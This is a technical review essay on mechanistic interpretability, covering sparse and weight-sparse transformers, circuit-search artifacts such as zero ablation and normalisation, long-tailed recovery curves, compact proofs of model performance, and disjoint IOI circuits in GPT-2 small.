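Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. In more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several of their nodes, which also had other functions. Individual weights do seem easier to understand, though. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have an identifiable role, far more than in ordinary models.

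### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program later repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks, and the results on the third were mixed. But the search could also find small circuits for things the model doesn't do.

A search over many possible ablations can apparently build a new behaviour out of the model's parts. In one test, the "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet a circuit of about 30 nodes reached over 95% accuracy on it. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

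Another test used sentences with two people, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. The two people always had different genders in the prompts used for the search, so a circuit could succeed by using the second person's gender and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those prompts right.

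Normalisation can also hide a tail from this kind of search. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 towards the right answer, and the model divides the total by a scale of 20, which gives 0.5. If the circuit keeps only two of those nodes and removes most of the rest of the model, the scale might fall to 4. The result is again 2/4 = 0.5, so the other eight nodes seem unnecessary. With the scale held at 20, the two nodes give only 0.1. When the researcher held the scales at their original values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

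Gao and colleagues adjusted for a related problem by fitting a scale and a shift to each circuit's final logits, but said they weren't sure this was justified. If four identical components each add 1 to a logit difference, multiplying one of them by four reproduces the full result, so the other three are left out of the count.

Gao and colleagues had also anticipated part of the criticism, accepting that their circuits don't meet the standard of causal scrubbing. But they argued that replacing activations with averages should harm performance much more often than help it, and showed that ablating their circuits badly damaged the full model. The made-up rule is a counterexample to the first argument, though perhaps not a decisive one, because the replication used zeros instead of averages. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later thought averages might have given more faithful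 ones.

In reply, one of the developers of parameter decomposition reported the same problem in their own work. With enough nodes to choose from, a search can remove a set whose effects cancel in a way that produces the right answer. The developer suggested testing a circuit against random or adversarial combinations of ablations, as Bushnaq and colleagues do. The same concern applies to Oskin's sets of about eight components, because that search also used zero ablation and checked its progress against the known answer.

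The replication's criticism is of the search, so whether sparse training itself works is still an open question. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* points out that few nonzero weights guarantee few connections, at least when the units are neurons and residual-stream entries. It is still uncertain how much smaller the circuits are when a test requires them to work the way the model does.

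### From retrained models to ordinary ones

A sparse model trained from scratch shows that a behaviour can depend on few connections, but an ordinary model may still spread the same behaviour across many. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) started instead with two ordinary models, GPT-2 and OLMo-7B. They added a gate to every attention link between two token positions, then continued training with a penalty on open gates. They reduced the penalty whenever the model's loss rose above a target.

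GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention links and OLMo 0.44%. Loss rose only slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo. Circuits that accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer had up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. Elimadi's adversarial training also gave smaller circuits at strict targets, though it didn't aim for sparsity directly.

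Draye and colleagues take their result to suggest that much of the computation in attention is redundant. That may be true, but continued training can also move computation from many links to a few, so a link that was useful in the original model could become unnecessary. Showing that the original model already had a compact circuit would require finding the same circuit there and testing it without changing the weights.

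Ordinary training can make circuits smaller. Yao and colleagues followed Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M through training. The models learned agreement within the first 2% of training steps, but the number of neurons needed for half of the effect at the subject generally kept falling long after that, though not steadily. In Pythia-1B, the number was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. The main attention head also changed during training, so a model can reorganise how it does a task even when its accuracy barely changes.

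To connect the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a fixed ordinary one, with "bridges" at every layer that translate each model's activations into the other's. In the sparse model, they found a channel that recorded the type of quotation mark. When they changed its value from double to single and carried the change across the bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. Both examples suggest that the ordinary model has a usable direction for something the sparse model stores in one channel. Gao and colleagues did not measure how much of the ordinary model's behaviour these directions account for, so the length of the ordinary model's tail in these units is still unknown.

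## Does a long tail show that no compact algorithm exists?

The last tenth of a behaviour can take thousands of edges to recover. Whether this shows that the model has no compact algorithm, only many small adjustments, depends partly on what "compact" means.

### Three meanings of compact

A behaviour can be compact in three senses:

- It uses few components, so a small circuit reaches the recovery target.
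- It has a short description, so a few lines of code or a formula predict what the model does.
- It has a short proof, so someone can guarantee how well the model performs without running it on every input.

A recovery curve measures only the number of components, which can be large even when the algorithm has a short description. In Gao and Gao's circuit, for example, about ninety weak heads carry out one lookup, and a formula with two identifiable constants per head predicts their attention on a kind of prompt not used to fit it, though it fails on longer prompts. A circuit with very few components can also be hard to describe, because a single component can be complex. An MLP block in GPT-2 small, for instance, counts as one component but contains about 4.7 million weights.

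### The argument from the tail

The argument against a compact algorithm has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Recovering nearly all of the performance takes very many components.
2. That number reflects the model and not the test.
3. What those components do has no short description.
4. So no compact algorithm accounts for the behaviour.

If steps 1 and 2 are right, the behaviour depends on many components. But the conclusion that no compact algorithm exists is about how briefly the behaviour can be described, so it also depends on step 3, which a recovery curve doesn't test.

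The conclusion that no compact algorithm exists could be about the task or about the model. The IOI task does have a compact algorithm, which is to answer with the name that appears only once. We don't yet know whether a compact algorithm accounts for what the model computes. On the strictest reading, it would have to predict how strongly GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" on each prompt, and which 0.7% of prompts the model gets wrong.

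### Ruling out smaller circuits

Step 1 is harder to establish than it looks. A researcher can show that some set of k components suffices by finding one that works, but to show that no smaller set suffices, they have to rule out every smaller set. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this difference precise.

They tried both on attention heads in seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They replaced the outputs of a few heads at the last token with values from a prompt with a different answer. A set counted as sufficient if the model switched to the other answer more than 90% of the time. Ruling out each head on its own took about 1,000 interventions per model, and ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000.

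This established the exact size of the smallest sufficient set for six of the 16 combinations of model and task. Recalling a country's capital takes exactly two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and exactly three in the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion.

*Circuit Condensation* reports testing every subset of edges in each of 19 very small circuits. In the worst case, a circuit had kept 12 edges when 3 were enough. The matching circuits in models without the extra training had a median of 416 edges, which is far too many for an exhaustive check. At that size, step 1 relies on particular searches having failed to find a smaller circuit.

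Small batches of prompts add a further error. Simulations by He and colleagues followed the usual practice of estimating success rates on a batch and accepting any set of components that clears the threshold. When a set's true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this procedure still accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The number of trials needed for a reliable answer grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the threshold, so halving the gap quadruples the number of trials. That makes crossings in the flat part of Elimadi's IOI curve especially hard to locate.

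### Equally accurate models with different circuits

Step 2 is also in doubt for the IOI curve, because a poor ranking, misleading replacement values or unsuitable units could each lengthen its tail. Even if better tests confirmed the long tail, it would be a property of one trained model rather than of the task, since Elimadi's adversarially trained model does the task about as well with a shorter tail.

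He and colleagues found the same kind of variation in much smaller circuits. They trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether the number of ones so far in a sequence was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

They also compared five language models with GPT-2 small's architecture, trained the same way from different random seeds. At a 95% threshold, some needed two heads for IOI and others needed three. In one model, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training.

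A long tail in one model can't show that the task lacks a compact solution. It also doesn't settle how the model itself solves the task, because a network that runs a simple procedure may also have learned many redundant or slightly useful connections that another training run would have left out.

### A thousand copies or a thousand exceptions

To test step 3, imagine two models with 1,000 components each. In the first, every component runs the same ten-line program, makes its own small errors, and adds its answer to a common total. The component at rank r has influence proportional to 1/r. In the second, every component stores the answer to one type of question and does nothing on other types. The type at rank r comes up with frequency proportional to 1/r.

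If the small errors average out, the two models have the same recovery curve. In both, 24 components recover 50% of the performance, 473 recover 90%, and 928 recover 99%. But ten lines of code and a rule for the weights describe the first model, while the second needs a list of 1,000 separate entries. With a million components, that list would be 1,000 times longer, and the first model's description would barely change. So the curve alone can't establish step 3.

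Looking at prompts separately would tell these two models apart, because each stored answer matters only for its own type of question. It would not distinguish the copies from 1,000 different rules of thumb that each help a little on every prompt. To do that, a researcher would have to examine what the components compute. They could work out the program from 100 components and test whether it predicts what the other 900 do. They could also change something the program uses, such as which name appears twice, and check whether all the contributions change accordingly.

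The copies also have errors that may have no short description, so an exact account of the first model might have to list them one by one. But if 1,000 equally weighted copies make independent errors, their average is only about 1/32 as noisy as a single copy. The ten-line program would then predict the model's answers very well while leaving out most of the details specific to each component. Whether step 3 is true therefore depends on how exact the description has to be.

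### What it costs to name the edges

One way to put a number on a long list is to count the bits it takes to say which edges it contains. Choosing k edges out of 32,491 takes

bits = log₂ (number of ways to choose k edges from 32,491)

That comes to about 6,400 bits for 1,000 edges and 32,500 bits for 16,000. In Elimadi's ordinarily trained model, those circuits have F values of 0.87 and 0.98 respectively. The first 87 percentage points therefore take about 74 bits each, and the next 11 take about 2,400 bits each.

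Suppose the intact model's logit difference is 3.56, the average for the original GPT-2 small, and that swapping the names exactly reverses it. The intact model's odds in favour of the correct name are then about 35 to 1. A circuit with an F of 0.87 has a logit difference of 2.63, or odds of about 14 to 1, and one with an F of 0.98 has a difference of 3.42, or about 30 to 1. Both circuits give the correct name the higher logit on such a prompt, but the larger circuit's odds are much closer to the intact model's.

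The gain can also be measured in bits. Encoding the model's random choices between the two names would take about 0.02 more bits per prompt with the smaller circuit's probabilities than with the larger circuit's. The longer list takes up 26,000 more bits, so it would save bits overall only after about 1.2 million prompts.

However, the amount of information needed to specify a list of edges is a poor measure of how hard a circuit is to describe. "Keep every edge" requires almost no information and gives an F of 1, but explains nothing. The amount needed peaks when the circuit contains half of the edges. Anyone who already has the model can also specify the longer list very briefly, as the top 16,000 edges by EAP-IG score. None of these descriptions covers what the edges carry or how the receiving components use it.

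A rule could replace the list if it were short and had few exceptions. Suppose a rule takes 1,000 bits to state and misclassifies 1% of the edges. Specifying those 325 exceptions takes about 2,600 bits, so the rule and its exceptions take about 3,600 bits, compared with 32,500 for the list. Even with exceptions for 10% of the edges, the total would be about 16,200 bits, half the length of the list.

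The rule would also have to describe what the edges do in order to explain anything. "Keep every edge that carries the position of the repeated name to a head that copies names" would be a candidate, but "keep every edge above this attribution score" would not. The rule should also work on edges and prompts that weren't used to devise it, and circuits built from it should recover as much performance as those built from the list.

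### Short proofs and structureless noise

The best evidence for something like step 3 comes from attempts to prove how well a model performs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP.

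The models averaged 99.92% accuracy, and all appeared to use the same procedure. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each step up in size multiplies the attention by about 3.4.

Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into proofs. Each proof is a calculation on the model's weights that guarantees a minimum accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. Its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

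| Method of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |

The proof in the middle row relies on the fact that if these models are right on certain simple sequences, they must be right on the more varied ones made from the same numbers. The shortest proof also uses the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size. Where the explanation doesn't cover part of the model, the proof has to use that part's most damaging values instead of its averages. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

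Small errors are the main obstacle to a useful guarantee. The matrix that determines the head's attention consists almost entirely of one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, so ignoring the rest adds little error. But the matrix is a product of several others. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of those separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

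For a simpler example, suppose 10,000 components each add an error of 0.01, up or down at random. The errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. A proof that doesn't use the errors' directions has to allow for a total of 100. A model with a margin of 10 would be safe in practice, but nobody could prove it without checking the components. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors, which they call structureless, fail to build up.

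If the tail of a circuit consists of noise like this, it may well have no short description, but that doesn't show that no compact algorithm exists for the behaviour. A behaviour can have a short description without having a short proof that is also tight. One sentence describes what these models do and is accurate for nearly every input, yet the shortest proof in the table guarantees only 70% accuracy. Part of what a proof has to bound may not matter, since removing the attention terms that depend on a number's position left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 99.93%.

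Proofs measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, which is why *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them as a test. But a simple and accurate explanation can still score badly if the leftover noise takes a lot of computation to bound, and this limits how far proofs can serve as a general test of explanations.

No short proofs are available yet for language models, whether or not the tail is long. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build them from crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but describe several layers with one set of features. Each layer multiplies the error from the layer below by the layer's sensitivity and adds a new error. If every layer could double the error and add 0.01, the error bound after 12 layers would be about 41. The method gives useful bounds for single MLP layers but not for a whole model.

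Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, likewise work one layer at a time, because current verification tools can't handle a full language model. They measured how much sparse autoencoders and similar substitutes can differ from the original model when synonyms replace words in the input. They used an automated attack to find errors that actually occur, and a proof to put an upper bound on the error. In GPT-2, both figures rise in the later layers, so loose proofs alone don't explain the growing error. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further by giving circuits with provable guarantees, including some about their size, but so far only for vision models.

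### Two circuits with almost nothing in common

Another way to challenge step 1 is to produce small circuits that do the task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen and colleagues) looked for several circuits for the same task in GPT-2 small. It mainly used the method from *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024), which optimises a mask on every edge, as Edge Pruning does, but replaces the missing edges with zeros. The search rewards a circuit for giving the right answers, for being small, and for leaving the rest of the model unable to do the task. After finding one circuit, Chen and colleagues searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

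Chen and colleagues found two IOI circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both answered every prompt correctly. The circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either. They describe this overlap as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges.

Yu and colleagues argue that accuracy is the most direct test of whether a circuit can do the task, and point out that a few extreme prompts can distort an average logit difference. But accuracy is a lenient target, so these circuits don't refute step 1.

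A stricter target also made the circuits more alike. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning searches repeatedly. When they scored the circuits only on the task, 35 of the 644 edges that appeared in any circuit appeared in all of them. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, 226 of 787 did.

Even with accuracy as the measure, the searches produced overlapping circuits. Twenty circuits found with the penalty, averaging 929 edges each, had 11 edges in common. Chen and colleagues emphasise how small this overlap is, at 0.15% of all the edges used. But twenty random sets of that size would almost certainly have none in common, and circuits made only of shared edges still got over 90% of prompts right when 11 edges remained.

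From those 11 edges, they extracted a three-edge circuit. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. With every other edge set to zero, it got 86.7% of IOI prompts right.

This head is one of the negative name mover heads in Wang and colleagues' IOI study. In the intact model, it attends mostly to the correct name and lowers that name's logit. The three-edge circuit sets the head's query and key inputs to zero, so it should attend equally to every token. If it then lowers the logit of each name it attends to, it lowers the repeated name's logit twice and the correct name's only once, so the correct name ends up with the higher logit. That would solve the task, but not in the way the head works in the intact model.

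Other results also suggest that the intact model doesn't use these circuits the way they work in isolation. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing. The edges form a chain, so removing one already breaks it. The extra damage from removing a second presumably comes from other routes through the same components.

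The two larger circuits don't compensate for each other's removal either. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit, they also removed 96 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. The model kept the other 1,193 and everything else outside the first circuit, but got only 46.2% of prompts right. The 96 edges may have been essential, or the second circuit may work only when the rest of the network is switched off. The search also favoured circuits whose removal harms performance in this way.

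Chen and colleagues argue that even the three-edge core is unnecessary. Without it, they couldn't find a good circuit for the whole task, but they could when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when the order is fixed, the correct answer is always the first name or always the second, so a circuit can succeed without detecting which name appears twice.

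The same doubt applies to Oskin's sets of about eight components. The tests by He and colleagues are better evidence about the intact model, because they changed only the chosen heads and left the rest of the network running. But those heads may only pass on an answer that many earlier components computed.

### Why small circuits are easy to find

Chen and colleagues explain their results with what they call the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis. It holds that a language model contains many circuits for the same task that all work but share few edges. The argument for it is a matter of counting:

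1. Assume that each edge changes the logits on each prompt by a fixed amount, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects.
2. Divide the range of possible totals into small cells.
3. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must fall in the same cell and produce nearly the same logits.
4. If one cell contains enough circuits, at least two of them must have few edges in common.
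5. If both circuits are close enough to the full model, and the model's top answer has a safe lead over the others, all three give the same answers.

For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose a circuit of 10 edges from 20. If each edge contributes a whole number from 0 to 100, there are only 1,001 possible totals, so at least 185 circuits must have the same total.

The counting shows only that two circuits match each other. Both could give a total of 300 when the full model gives 700. Their closeness to the model is an assumption, and it is harder to justify than their match with each other.

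The counting argument also guarantees much less as the test gets larger. The proof uses one edge per head or MLP block, which gives 156 edges in GPT-2 small and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Every additional number that the circuits must match, such as the logit difference on another prompt, at least doubles the number of cells. With 156 such numbers, there are more cells than circuits, and the guarantee no longer holds. If each number has 1,000 cells, using all 32,491 edges would extend the guarantee to about 720 numbers for circuits of 1,158 edges. Similar circuits may still exist beyond that point, because effects on similar prompts are related, but the proof doesn't guarantee them.

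The hypothesis may well be true, and it weakens both sides of the dispute about compactness. The counting argument applies equally to arbitrary numbers and to the parts of an algorithm, so a thorough search might find a small circuit whether or not the model uses a compact procedure. And a long list of components from one search doesn't show that every circuit has to be long.

Circuits that share no edges can also run the same algorithm. In the imaginary model with 1,000 copies, any two groups with no copies in common give the same answers using the same ten-line algorithm. The low overlap that Chen and colleagues found between circuits is good evidence against a single list of edges responsible for the behaviour, but it doesn't show how many different algorithms the model uses.

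### An approximate algorithm with a remainder

Between a complete compact algorithm and none at all lies a middle position:

score on a prompt = what a short algorithm predicts + an unstructured remainder

On this view, the algorithm accounts for most of the behaviour, and the remainder is real but has no short description. This fits Gross and colleagues' tiny transformers, which have one strong pattern plus weak noise. It also fits the induction heads study, where one general idea recovered far more than a list of special cases did.

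The middle position needs limits, or it could fit any result. It predicts that the algorithm will keep its share of the recovery on new prompts, and that changing one of the algorithm's intermediate quantities in the intact model will change the answer as expected. The remaining components should together have a larger effect than random groups of components, and this effect should recur when the test is repeated. But a rule devised to describe their effect on some prompts should fail to predict it on others.

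Several findings would count against the view that a model combines a compact algorithm with a real remainder of weak components. The remainder would not be a real part of the model's computation if it disappeared with a better ranking, better units or less harmful replacement values. The algorithm would not be the model's own if it worked only inside a circuit selected by a search, and changing its quantities had no effect on the intact model. And if the remainder often determined which answer ranked first, the algorithm wouldn't account for the behaviour even approximately.

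A short rule for the remainder would also refute the middle position, by showing that a complete, compact algorithm exists. The rule would count only if stating it took fewer bits than it saved in predicting the model's behaviour on new prompts. The induction-head study shows that a remainder can easily look unstructured before someone understands it.

A single good rule can refute step 3. Failed attempts to find one make the step more plausible, but nobody can prove that no such rule exists, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest description of something.

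Comparing models trained in the same way from different random seeds would give better evidence. If their remainders rise and fall on the same prompts, they probably come from something in the training text or the task, which may be possible to describe. If the remainders are unrelated, they are more likely to be accidents of each training run.
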